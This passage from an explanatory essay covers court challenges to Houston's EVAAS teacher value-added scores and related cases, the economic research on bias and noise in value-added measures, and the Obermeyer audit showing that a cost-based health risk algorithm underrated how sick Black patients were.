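| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference | Pupils met expected growth |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below | Pupils fell short of average growth |
| Less than −2 | Well below | Pupils fell substantially short of expected growth |

Dividing by the standard error gives some protection to teachers with small classes, but it also means that the rating does not measure the size of a shortfall. Suppose teacher A's pupils fall 3 points short of expected growth, with a standard error of 2, and teacher B's pupils fall 1.5 points short, with a standard error of 0.6. A's index is −1.5 and B's is −2.5. B is therefore rated "well below" and A only "below", although A's pupils fell twice as far short. An index of −2.5 is good evidence of a shortfall, but not of a substantial one. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who gave evidence for the teachers,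 added that there is no meaningful difference between an index of −2.01 and one of −1.99, although they fall on different sides of a cut-off.

That cut-off mattered because the district had a target for removing teachers below it. In 2012 the district made "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" a reason not to renew a contract. It also aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of teachers with ineffective ratings, and the school board's monitoring system set the cut-off at −2.00. The district judged principals partly on whether it was "exiting" enough of these teachers.

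In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of them left, far fewer than the 85 per cent that the goal implied. The opinion gives no comparable figure for teachers with better ratings, some of whom will also have left each year, so these percentages cannot show how many departures the scores caused.

The district maintained that it had never dismissed anyone solely for a low value-added score. Smith thought the record indicated otherwise. Zeph Capo, the union's president, had identified from district documents twelve members whose contracts the district had terminated for low scores between 2012 and 2014. These were continuing contracts, which a Texas district can end only for good cause. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without termination proceedings. The district confirmed that four of them had received letters saying the board had accepted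 a recommendation to terminate them over their pupils' progress or value-added scores. The district had also approved severance packages for dozens of other teachers whom it had proposed to remove for poor performance and lack of pupil progress.

### A correct score and a valid score

The district asked for summary judgment, which meant asking Smith to reject the union's claims without a trial. A judge considering such a request must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the other side, so a claim that survives is not yet proved. Because the union wanted an injunction rather than damages, it needed to show only that the system posed a realistic threat to its members' jobs, not that the district had wrongly dismissed any particular teacher.

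Smith distinguished between a score's accuracy and its validity. He used "accuracy" to mean that the software worked properly and applied SAS's own method to the right test results. He wrote that whether an accurate score reliably measures a teacher's effectiveness was a separate question. Mathematica's errors in Washington made scores inaccurate. A correctly calculated score that missed most of what good teaching involves would be accurate but not valid.

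The one claim that survived was about accuracy and rested on *procedural due process*, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's property, which for most of these teachers included their jobs. The teachers argued that they could not check their scores. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction, because the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's score.

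Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. Smith concluded that Houston's teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. SAS was entitled to keep its trade secrets, but a district could not base dismissals on a secret algorithm if that denied teachers due process.

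Smith ruled for the district on the other three claims. One of them, a substantive due process claim, concerned the scores' validity. The union argued that EVAAS scores had no rational relationship to the district's goal of having an effective teacher in every classroom. It said the scores were highly volatile, biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, and at odds with other measures of teaching. Smith held that even if all these criticisms were right, the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results.

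Federal courts had already rejected similar challenges in Florida and Tennessee. One of the Tennessee judges gave examples of measures that would be irrational, such as rating a Tennessee teacher by the test scores of pupils in Arizona. A measure can be much better than that and still be a poor basis for dismissing a teacher. The Houston ruling is therefore not a finding on whether value-added scores are valid.

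In evidence on this claim, Rothstein agreed under questioning that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between EVAAS scores and effectiveness, if effectiveness means a teacher's causal effect on growth in standardized test scores. That definition treats the label as the intended outcome. Someone who accepts it has good reason to use the scores, but Rothstein's answer doesn't help a district judge whether test scores capture enough of what good teachers do.

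The union also claimed that the system was too vague. Smith disagreed, because the district had warned teachers that they could lose their jobs over a low score and had explained in general terms how EVAAS worked. In his view, a rule can be clear even if it is unfair or prone to error.

The final claim, under equal protection, was that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom practice with teachers' value-added scores. The district denied having such a policy. Smith found a genuine dispute about the facts, but ruled that the practice would not classify teachers and that EVAAS had in any case passed the test of rationality. Although the claim failed, the allegation matters because observations are one of the few checks on a value-added score, and they stop being a check if supervisors adjust them to match it. *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*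 (Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2012) had already reported accounts from some Houston teachers that this was happening.

The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). The district had ended its contract with SAS the year before. Like the ruling, the settlement deals with the accuracy of the scores, so a district with a public formula and open data could probably comply with it and still dismiss teachers over scores that measure the wrong thing.

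### Lederman's score and New Mexico's ratings

A year before the Houston opinion, a New York judge struck down the score of Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck. Her growth score, New York's version of value-added, fell from 14 out of 20 in 2012–13 to 1 out of 20 in 2013–14, and her rating dropped from "effective" to "ineffective". The next year it returned to "effective". Her pupils' results barely changed when the score fell. In 2012–13, 68.75 per cent of her pupils met the state standard in each subject. In 2013–14, 61.1 per cent met it in English and 72.2 per cent in mathematics, compared with a state average of 31 per cent.

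The Supreme Court, Albany County, which is a trial court despite its name, decided *Matter of Lederman v King* in 2016. The state argued that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth. Her pupils had high scores, but 26 of the 32 had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. The state also identified the 100 teachers whose pupils were most like hers, and 85 of those teachers had been rated effective or highly effective. This is a serious reply because it suggests that a teacher could do well under the model with a class like Lederman's, but it does not explain why her own score fell so far and then recovered.

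It is difficult for teachers to show growth in pupils who already score at the top of the scale. One of Lederman's pupils, for example, scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, in the highest percentile, and the model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The pupil answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly in fourth grade, which gave a score of 377. Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that result.

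Justice Roger McDonough ruled that Lederman's 2013–14 score was arbitrary and capricious. He cited evidence of bias against teachers whose pupils are at either end of the ability range, the small size of her class, the limited room for high-scoring pupils to improve, and the unexplained swing in her score from 14 to 1. He found it most telling that the state fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance. According to one of Lederman's experts, 7 per cent of teachers would be rated "ineffective" every year, however much pupils across the state improved. This objection concerns the rating scale, so it would apply even if the model estimated every teacher's effect perfectly.

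The ruling affected only one score. By then, New York had suspended the use of growth scores in employment decisions until after 2018–19, so McDonough declined to rule on the growth model as a whole. The state also said that Lederman had suffered no adverse employment action. According to Education Week (2016), this appeared to be the first time a court had sided with a teacher in a dispute over evaluation methods, but the decision was narrow.

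In December 2015 Judge David Thomson barred New Mexico from using its statewide evaluations to punish or reward teachers before a trial planned for April (KRWG, *Injunction Blocks New Mexico Teacher Evaluation System Until April Trial*, 2015). Growth in test scores counted for up to half of a teacher's rating. Sawchuk (2015), in *New Mexico Court Halts Schools’ Use of Teacher Evaluation System*, quotes Thomson as calling the state "a Beta test where the teachers bear the burden". Thomson complained mainly of inconsistency, because the factors in a rating varied alarmingly from one school district to another and it was hard to work out how they combined.

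The state said it had not used the results to penalize anyone. But soon after the ruling, Albuquerque's school district stopped punishments linked to test scores, according to NM Political Report's *APS halts teacher punishments tied to test scores*. Amrein-Beardsley's *New Mexico’s Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston’s Precedent-Setting Ruling* reports that the courts repeatedly postponed the trial and that the ban on consequences was still in force about two years later. The state kept evaluating teachers in the meantime, and Education Week (2017) reported that the state had stuck with its system despite years of pushback. Such an injunction protects people until a trial can settle the facts, so it does not establish that any teacher's rating was wrong.

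### Houston's dispute over pay in 2025

During its lawsuit, Houston told the court that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of pupils' performance to evaluate teachers. That figure covers much more than value-added models, and some states and districts had begun to abandon such measures by 2017.

The Houston district was back in court in 2025 over teacher pay. A new Texas law provided raises of $2,500 or $5,000 depending on a teacher's years of service. The district wanted to base the raises on performance ratings, under an exemption for districts with state-approved evaluation systems. Judge Cheryl Elliott Thornton blocked the plan, according to Texas AFT's *Houston Federation of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute*. The union had argued that Houston's evaluation system lacked the state's approval. The report does not mention value-added scores,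 and a performance rating need not include one. The dispute is therefore evidence that Houston still wanted ratings to affect pay in 2025, but not that it had returned to EVAAS or a similar model.

### How many dismissals were mistaken

Houston's policies, targets and letters leave little doubt that the district ended some teachers' employment because of their value-added scores. They also show that this often happened through a resignation or severance package before any formal dismissal. The number of teachers affected is much less certain. In spring 2011 Houston did not renew 221 teachers' contracts, and some of the letters cited low value-added scores or a lack of pupil progress. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins asked the district how many letters did so and received no answer. A union official put the number at more than 100.

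The teachers whose stories are known in detail are not a representative sample. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins studied four of the Houston teachers because a lawyer had hired Amrein-Beardsley to testify for them. She and Rothstein gave evidence against the scores in both the Houston lawsuit and Lederman's, so the two cases are not fully independent. Teachers with undeservedly high scores, like 22 in Washington, have no reason to appeal or contact a reporter.

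Even with a complete list of dismissals, determining how many were mistakes would require evidence of how well each teacher taught that did not depend on the same test scores. A dismissal hearing might have produced some of this evidence, but none of the twelve union members in Houston went through one.

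## Experiments on what value-added scores measure

Economists have tested value-added scores directly, often on thousands of teachers at once. They have studied whether a score measures only a teacher's effect on test results or also reflects which pupils were in the class, how far chance can move one teacher's score, and whether teachers who raise test scores also do the other things that people want from good teaching. A score can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

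### The regression and its errors

Koedel and colleagues write the standard model as a regression. In slightly simpler notation, it is

Y_it = β0 + β1 · Y_i,t−1 + β2 · X_it + β3 · S_it + μ_j + e_it

Y_it is pupil i's test score this year, and Y_i,t−1 is their score last year. X_it covers facts about the pupil, such as eligibility for free lunches, and S_it covers facts about the school and class, such as the classmates' average earlier score. The teacher's effect is μ_j, and e_it is everything else. In the example with Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, β0 was 20 and β1 was 0.7. It used the two-step version, which leaves μ_j out of the regression and then averages each class's gaps. If better teachers tend to work with richer pupils, the two-step version can attribute part of the teachers' effect to the pupils' background. The one-step version can instead correct too little for background.

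A class's average gap contains more than the teacher's effect. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, separates the rest into a part that stays with a teacher from year to year and parts that change. If a principal always gives the hyperactive pupils to the same teacher, the error is permanent, and extra years of data don't remove this bias. A dog barking outside one classroom on the day of the test causes a temporary error, or noise, which averages out over more years of data.

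Shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, is a remedy for noise only. The earlier formula, V ÷ (V + E), allowed for chance variation among individual pupils. The barking dog disturbs the whole class at once, so it requires another term, C, for the variance of classroom shocks:

multiplier = V ÷ (V + C + E)

In the earlier example, a class of 24 had V = 4 and E = 2. If C is 4, the multiplier drops from 0.67 to 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and a 3-point gap shrinks to 1.2 points instead of 2. A bigger class would reduce E but not C. Three years of data would reduce the noise variance, E + C, from 6 to 2 and raise the multiplier to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67.

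### Assigning pupils by lottery

The most direct way to look for bias is to assign classes to teachers at random instead of letting the principal decide. Researchers use value-added scores from earlier years, when pupils were assigned as usual, to predict how the classes' results will differ at the end of the year. If two teachers' scores differ by 3 points, their classes should end up 3 points apart on average. If the gap is only 2.4 points, the ratio of the actual to the predicted difference, λ, is 0.8. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, define *forecast bias* as 1 − λ, which here is 20 per cent.

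Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger published an experiment of this kind in Los Angeles in 2008. Koedel and colleagues report its estimates of λ as 0.85 in mathematics and 0.99 in reading. The larger Measures of Effective Teaching project obtained estimates of 1.04 in mathematics and 0.70 in reading in 2013. Its predictions came from a composite that gave most of the weight to value-added but included other measures of teaching. None of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no forecast bias.

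This support is weaker than it sounds because, according to Rothstein, experimental estimates of λ have standard errors of around 0.2 or more. With a standard error of 0.2, an estimate of 0.85 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 1.24, which is compatible with both no bias (λ = 1) and a bias of one half (λ = 0.5).

Non-compliance adds to the uncertainty, because some pupils do not stay with the teacher the lottery gave them. Suppose half of each class leaves for other classrooms with average teachers. A true difference of 3 points between two teachers then shows up as 1.5 points between the groups the lottery assigned to them. Analysts can double the 1.5 points to recover the true difference, but this also doubles the margin of error. They cannot just drop the pupils who moved, because those pupils may differ from the ones who stayed.

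The experiments also included only pairs or groups of teachers whose principal agreed to assign classes among them by lottery. A principal who thinks one teacher is much better with difficult pupils has a good reason to refuse, and bias is most likely in those cases. Because the lotteries took place within schools, they provide little information about sorting between schools.

Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality*, ran a later experiment with 66 mathematics teachers in four districts. They combined their results with those of the two earlier experiments and again found that value-added scores were unbiased predictors. Teachers' classroom observation scores from ordinary years also predicted, without bias, how observers rated their mathematics teaching after the lottery. This gives some support to districts that use observations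 to check value-added scores. The experiment was too small to show whether pupils' ratings of their teachers were also unbiased predictors.

### Using staff changes in place of a lottery

To get a more precise answer than a lottery could give, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff used New York City school records covering more than 2.5 million pupils and 18 million tests. They matched most of these records to tax data, which include facts that value-added models leave out, such as parents' income. Children of richer parents had teachers with slightly higher value-added. But the link disappeared once the model controlled for the previous year's test scores, and leaving out the parents' characteristics then caused a forecast bias of at most 0.3 per cent.

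Sorting could still depend on traits missing from tax records, so Chetty and colleagues studied what happens when teachers join or leave a grade in a school. Suppose a school has four fourth-grade classes of equal size. A teacher with a value-added of 0.3 standard deviations leaves, and a newcomer with −0.1 takes over the class. The average value-added of the fourth-grade staff falls by 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1. If value-added scores reflect real effects, this year's fourth-graders should score 0.1 standard deviations lower than last year's. The comparison covers the whole grade, so it doesn't matter which pupils the principal put in which class. The researchers calculated value-added from other years so that a chance result wouldn't affect both the predicted and actual changes in test scores.

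Scores moved almost exactly as predicted. The forecast bias was 2.6 per cent, and the upper limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval was 9.1 per cent. The bias was 5 per cent in a model that controlled only for the pupil's own earlier scores, and more than 40 per cent in models without earlier scores. Most of the useful information about sorting is therefore in last year's scores, which nearly all value-added models include.

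The method assumes that a grade's pupils do not become stronger or weaker at the same time as its staff changes. Rothstein, who had testified for the Houston teachers, tested this assumption with records from North Carolina. Chetty and colleagues' method gave nearly the same result there. Rothstein then ran a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where none is possible. This year's fifth-grade teachers, for example, cannot have influenced their pupils' fourth-grade scores. Yet when the average value-added of a grade's staff rose by 1 point, the new pupils' scores from the year before were 0.14 points higher. The better-rated teachers had apparently received stronger pupils, who would have done better anyway.

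When Rothstein allowed for the pupils' earlier scores, λ fell to about 0.9. Most of the problem came from classes that Chetty and colleagues had left out because their teachers appeared in the data for only one year and so had no score from other years. Rothstein put these classes back, gave each of their teachers the average score, and preferred a λ of about 0.85, or a forecast bias of 15 per cent.

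Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff reject both objections in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017). Colleagues in the same grade tend to have similar value-added, so giving the missing teachers the average score introduces errors that make bias look larger. In schools with no missing teachers, the data from New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles all show no forecast bias. Rothstein considers those estimates too imprecise. Their standard error is about 4 percentage points instead of 2, which does not seem large enough to dismiss them.

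The reply to the placebo test is that earlier test scores also go into the value-added estimates. If a fourth-grade teacher moves up to fifth grade, some of the new pupils may have had the same teacher the year before, and their earlier scores will reflect that teacher's work. Events that affect several grades can also link teachers' value-added to their pupils' earlier scores. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2016), in *Using Lagged Outcomes to Evaluate Bias in Value-Added Models*, give the example of an honours curriculum that happens to match one year's state tests. It raises the value-added of the sixth-grade teachers and the scores of the fifth-graders who will be in their classes next year. Chetty and his colleagues simulated data with such shared shocks and no bias, and a similar placebo test still produced an "effect" of 0.7.

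The simulation proves that the test can raise a false alarm, but not that it did so in North Carolina. Chetty and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence from New York. When they removed teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the placebo effect fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, while the estimate of forecast bias did not change significantly. But Rothstein also found that staff changes in North Carolina coincided with changes in pupils' race and eligibility for free lunches, which shocks to test scores cannot explain. Chetty and colleagues reply that allowing for this lowers λ by only 3.5 percentage points, and that they found no comparable pattern in New York.

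Chetty was an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, where Rothstein testified for the other side, and the Houston district retained Friedman in its legal dispute with the teachers' union. The two sides' estimates are nevertheless fairly close. Chetty and colleagues point out that on either side's estimates, at least 86 per cent of the difference between teachers' scores reflects a real effect on tests. When a district estimates pupils' average gain from a policy, a forecast bias of 10 per cent reduces the expected gain by 10 per cent.

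### Teachers who appear to make pupils taller

Noise can create large differences between teachers' value-added scores even when the true differences are zero. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* by replacing test scores with pupils' height, which teachers do not influence. They used records of more than 360,000 New York pupils in grades 4 and 5, whose schools measured their height every year.

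Common versions of the value-added model produced substantial teacher "effects" on students' height. Fourth-graders whose teacher was rated one standard deviation better at adding height were 0.22 standard deviations taller, or about two-thirds of an inch. The corresponding figures were 0.29 standard deviations for mathematics and 0.26 for English.

Sorting does not seem to explain teachers' "effects" on height. More than 60 per cent of schools grouped pupils by earlier mathematics results, but only about 10 per cent appeared to group them by height. Teachers' "effects" on height in one year also had almost no positive correlation with their "effects" the next year, whereas for mathematics the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59.

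Bitler and colleagues shuffled the pupils among teachers 499 times to see what chance alone would produce. The spread of the "effects" on height fell to about 0.05 standard deviations, much less than in the real classes. Something must have affected whole classes, such as errors in how a school measured them, and the models counted it as a teacher effect. Models that used several years of data to separate lasting effects from shocks to a single class mostly reduced the effect on height to zero, though one version left a small effect, no larger than chance would produce.

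The same models still found lasting effects of between 0.09 and 0.20 standard deviations on mathematics and English, so the height study does not show that value-added in mathematics is an illusion. It does give strong reason to distrust a score from a single year, in which a classroom shock cannot be distinguished from good or bad teaching. Bitler and colleagues note that evaluation systems rarely use the safer models, partly because those models need several years of data and partly because officials want a score that responds to the current year's work.

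### How many average teachers a dismissal rule would catch

Test-score value-added is moderately stable. Koedel and colleagues report year-to-year correlations of 0.47 to 0.64 for standard models, and 0.18 to 0.33 for models that compare teachers only within schools. They add that performance measures for salespeople and baseball players are about as stable.

In *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, the journal version of a 2010 report, Schochet and Chiang (2013) estimated how often such instability leads to misclassification. When a district compares a teacher with the average, the error rate is likely to be about 35 per cent with one year of data and 25 per cent with three. The overall rates of false positives and false negatives are about 20 per cent with one year and 10 per cent with three.

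Suppose a district has 1,000 teachers, of whom 800 are average and 200 are weak, and sets its cut-off so that it makes both kinds of error equally often. The error rates for comparisons with the average then give these results:

| Data used | Average teachers flagged | Weak teachers flagged | Share of flagged teachers who are average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 280 | 130 | 68 per cent |
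| Three years | 200 | 150 | 57 per cent |

Average teachers outnumber weak ones among those flagged because there are so many more of them to begin with.

A district that dismisses teachers would probably choose a stricter cut-off, such as the lowest 10 per cent of scores. In the shrinkage example, true effects have a variance of 4 and one year's noise has a variance of 6, so the score has a reliability of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, which Rothstein treats as roughly typical. If effects and noise follow normal distributions, the lowest 10 per cent of one-year scores are those below about −4.05, and an exactly average teacher has a 5 per cent chance of scoring that low. Averaging scores over three years moves the cut-off to −3.14 and lowers that chance to 1.3 per cent.

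That is a large improvement on 35 and 25 per cent, but the stricter rule misses more weak teachers. A teacher whose true effect is −4, among the worst 2 or 3 per cent, scores above the one-year rule's cut-off about half the time. An average teacher also has about a 40 per cent chance of falling below the cut-off at least once in ten years if the district applies the one-year rule every year and the noise is independent each time.

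Staiger and Kane have argued that critics make too much of year-to-year changes. A district deciding whether to keep a teacher needs to predict the rest of that teacher's career, and one noisy score predicts a long-run average better than it predicts another noisy score. In the example, the correlation between two single years is 0.4, but the correlation between one year's score and the true effect is √0.4 = 0.63. Kane and Staiger (2014) report that teachers in the bottom quarter on a single year's value-added typically do worse for the rest of their careers than an average rookie. The comparison is sensible because a rookie may well be the replacement. However, the finding describes the bottom quarter as a group, and some teachers in it will do much better than the group as a whole.

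### Outcomes other than tests

Even a perfectly precise and unbiased score would measure only a teacher's effect on tests. The best evidence that this effect matters later comes from the tax records. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, found that pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college. In the main estimates, which Rothstein reprints, a teacher one standard deviation better raised college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, or about one extra student for every five classes of 25, and yearly earnings at age 28 by about $350. These figures fell to 0.71 points and $286 when the researchers accounted for parents' characteristics.

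These estimates of long-run effects are less secure than those for test scores. Families differ in ways that affect college and earnings but barely show up in a child's test results, so controlling for last year's score does less to correct for how pupils are sorted among teachers. In North Carolina, having a better teacher was associated with a rise of 0.60 percentage points in the share of pupils planning to attend college, but this fell to 0.36 when Rothstein controlled for more of the differences between teachers' pupils. When Rothstein estimated the long-run effects from staff changes and controlled for earlier scores, none was statistically different from zero.

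Chetty and colleagues object to that control for the same reason as before. They also argue that the North Carolina sample is too small to rule out either no effect or an effect larger than the one in New York. That seems right, so the North Carolina results neither confirm nor refute the link. The New York estimates based on staff changes did show a similar effect on college attendance, of 0.86 points.

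Even if the link is real, test scores may leave out a large part of good teaching. Kirabo Jackson found in 2018 that teachers' effects on pupils' behaviour, such as absences and suspensions, are largely separate from their effects on test scores. If the two were completely unrelated, half of the teachers a district dismissed for low value-added would be better than average at improving behaviour. Neither a lottery nor more years of test scores would reveal this problem, which is called omitted payoff bias.

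In *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov extended the comparison to crime. They estimated how elementary- and middle-school teachers affected students' test scores, attendance and discipline, and study skills, then examined whether each of these effects was related to teachers' effects on arrests, convictions and imprisonment in early adulthood. Teachers' effects on test scores were unrelated to their effects on later arrests, but teachers who improved attendance and reduced suspensions also reduced arrests.

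Test scores may mix valuable learning with material that pupils soon forget. *Making Teaching Last* (Gilraine and Pope, 2020) separates the part of value-added that persists into the following year from the part that does not. Pupils whose teachers had high lasting value-added did substantially better in the long run. A district could therefore improve its label without new tests, but it would have to wait another year for each score.

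### Right on average and wrong about one teacher

Forecast bias is an average, so it can be zero while every individual score is wrong. Suppose sorting is the only source of error, and four teachers have these scores and true effects:

| Teacher | Score | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | +2 | +3 |
| F | +2 | +1 |
| G | −2 | −1 |
| H | −2 | −3 |

The two teachers with scores of +2 have an average effect of 2, and the two with scores of −2 average −2, so a lottery would give a λ of 1. Yet each score is off by a point, and more data will not correct the errors if the principal assigns each teacher the same kinds of pupils every year. A district that wanted to replace its weakest teacher could not tell from the scores whether that was G or H.

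Rothstein estimates how common such errors might be. If the bias in teachers' scores is unrelated to their true effects, a λ of 0.85 implies that the variance of the bias is 1 ÷ 0.85 − 1, or about 18 per cent of the variance of true effects. More than a quarter of the teachers in the bottom 10 per cent would not belong there even if all the noise were removed from the scores. With three years of noisy scores, nearly half would not belong there. Chetty and colleagues reply that neither their method nor Rothstein's measures bias for individual teachers, and that Rothstein's figures depend on assumptions about how that bias is distributed. They accept that it could be even larger than Rothstein suggests and want new experiments to measure it directly.

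Noise alone can make a district's interests differ from a teacher's. With the same variances as before, 100 teachers with a one-year score of −5 before shrinkage would have an average true effect of 0.4 × −5 = −2. If the district replaced them all with average teachers, their pupils would gain 2 points on average, as the model predicts. But true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so roughly 10 of the 100 are better than the average teacher. These 10 have the same score as the other 90, and only further years of results or other evidence, such as classroom observations, could help the district identify them.

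## An audit of a health algorithm from the inside

A patient's risk score can be checked against later events, unlike a teacher's value-added score. Hospitals record how ill their patients turn out to be, and insurers record what those patients cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues compared a commercial algorithm's scores with both. They found the bias by accident, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). They were studying the effects of care management programmes when routine checks on a hospital's data showed that Black patients generally had lower scores than equally sick white patients.

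### What the researchers could see

Researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from the outside, because companies keep their models secret and hospitals protect medical records. They can often show that an algorithm treats two groups differently, but they have to guess why. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew its label, and could see each patient's later costs and health. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. Their paper does not name the product, but Nature identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro.

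The patients received primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, under contracts that left the hospital with some of the financial risk of their care. The main comparison covers 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white and gave no other race or ethnicity. Many appear in more than one year, so the data contain about 100,000 patient-years. The average age was 51, and 63 per cent were women. Commercial insurers covered 71.2 per cent of the sample, and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, covered the rest.

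The study included about seven white patients for every Black patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that this was not a problem because it reflected the data that exist. Averages for a small group are less precise, but the group's size alone doesn't make its members look sicker.

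The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The manufacturer had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. At this hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the care management programme. For each patient above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the patient's doctor information from medical records and insurance claims and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

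### Sicker patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score's calibration against both patients' health and their costs in the year after the claims. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in a patient's records for that year. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients were also sicker than white patients with the same score at lower percentiles.

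Physical measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to estimate that these gaps corresponded to differences in death rates of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for blood sugar. Those figures are extrapolated from other patients rather than based on deaths at this hospital, but they indicate that the differences were medically serious.

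Patients with the same score cost almost the same, however:

| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, all patients | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Yearly cost, all patients | $8,442 | $7,540 |

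The model was well calibrated on cost, the label it was trained to predict. Its errors were small, and if anything it slightly underestimated what Black patients would cost.

### Why equally ill patients cost different amounts

Black patients in the sample had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. The gap fell to $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific illnesses constant, so some of it reflects which illnesses people had.

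The hospital's records therefore match the earlier example of two groups with unequal spending per illness. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The manufacturer left out race, but this did not prevent the bias, because past bills already reflect how much care a patient tends to receive.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the role of past spending using artificial records that the audit team had released, which preserve the statistical patterns of the real ones without exposing any patient. They trained one model to predict cost from all 150 predictors, and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and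 more Black patients.

The $1,801 gap is an average, and the gap is less certain for patients with many chronic conditions. Middlebury's *Replication Study* (2024), a college exercise that uses the same artificial records, shows a fairly steady cost gap among people with up to five chronic conditions, who make up the vast majority. Above five, the gap varies widely in both directions because there are few patients and their costs differ greatly. Patients at the 97th percentile average four or five conditions, so many of them are in or near this uncertain range.

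Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to suggest two other explanations, poverty and race itself. Poverty is more common among Black patients and makes care harder to use even with insurance. Poor patients may live far from a clinic, have no time for an appointment because of work or children, or not know which symptoms need attention. Race may also affect care directly, because doctors may discriminate against Black patients or underestimate their pain, and Black patients trust the health system less. Some researchers trace this distrust partly to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. In a trial in Oakland, California, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those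 assigned to a white doctor.

The audit cannot show how much each of these contributes. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and planned hospital surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern fits a shortage of early care better than unnecessary treatment of white patients, though such treatment could in principle also explain some of the gap. Cost would be a misleading measure of illness in either case.

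### From 17.7 to 46.5 per cent

In the audit's best-known simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the Black share of patients scoring above the 97th percentile would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy. They compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next white patient to leave was as ill as the next Black patient to enter.

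Suppose a programme has ten places. Eight go to white patients with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 conditions, and two go to Black patients with 4 and 6. Four Black patients with 7, 6, 5 and 4 conditions and two white patients with 7 and 6 fall below the cut-off. If the swaps start with the healthiest white patient in the programme and the sickest Black patient outside it, the white patients with 1, 2 and 3 conditions lose their places to the Black patients with 7, 6 and 5. The next pair have 4 conditions each, so the process stops. Black patients now hold five of the ten places instead of two.

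The swaps only bring in Black patients, so these are not the ten sickest people. White patients with 7 and 6 conditions remain outside while two people with 4 conditions keep their places. If the programme took the ten patients with the most conditions, four of them would be Black. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore measures the size of the health gap at the cut-off, and is a poor forecast of whom a programme would select if it ranked everyone by illness. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a smaller programme that took the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2 per cent were Black.

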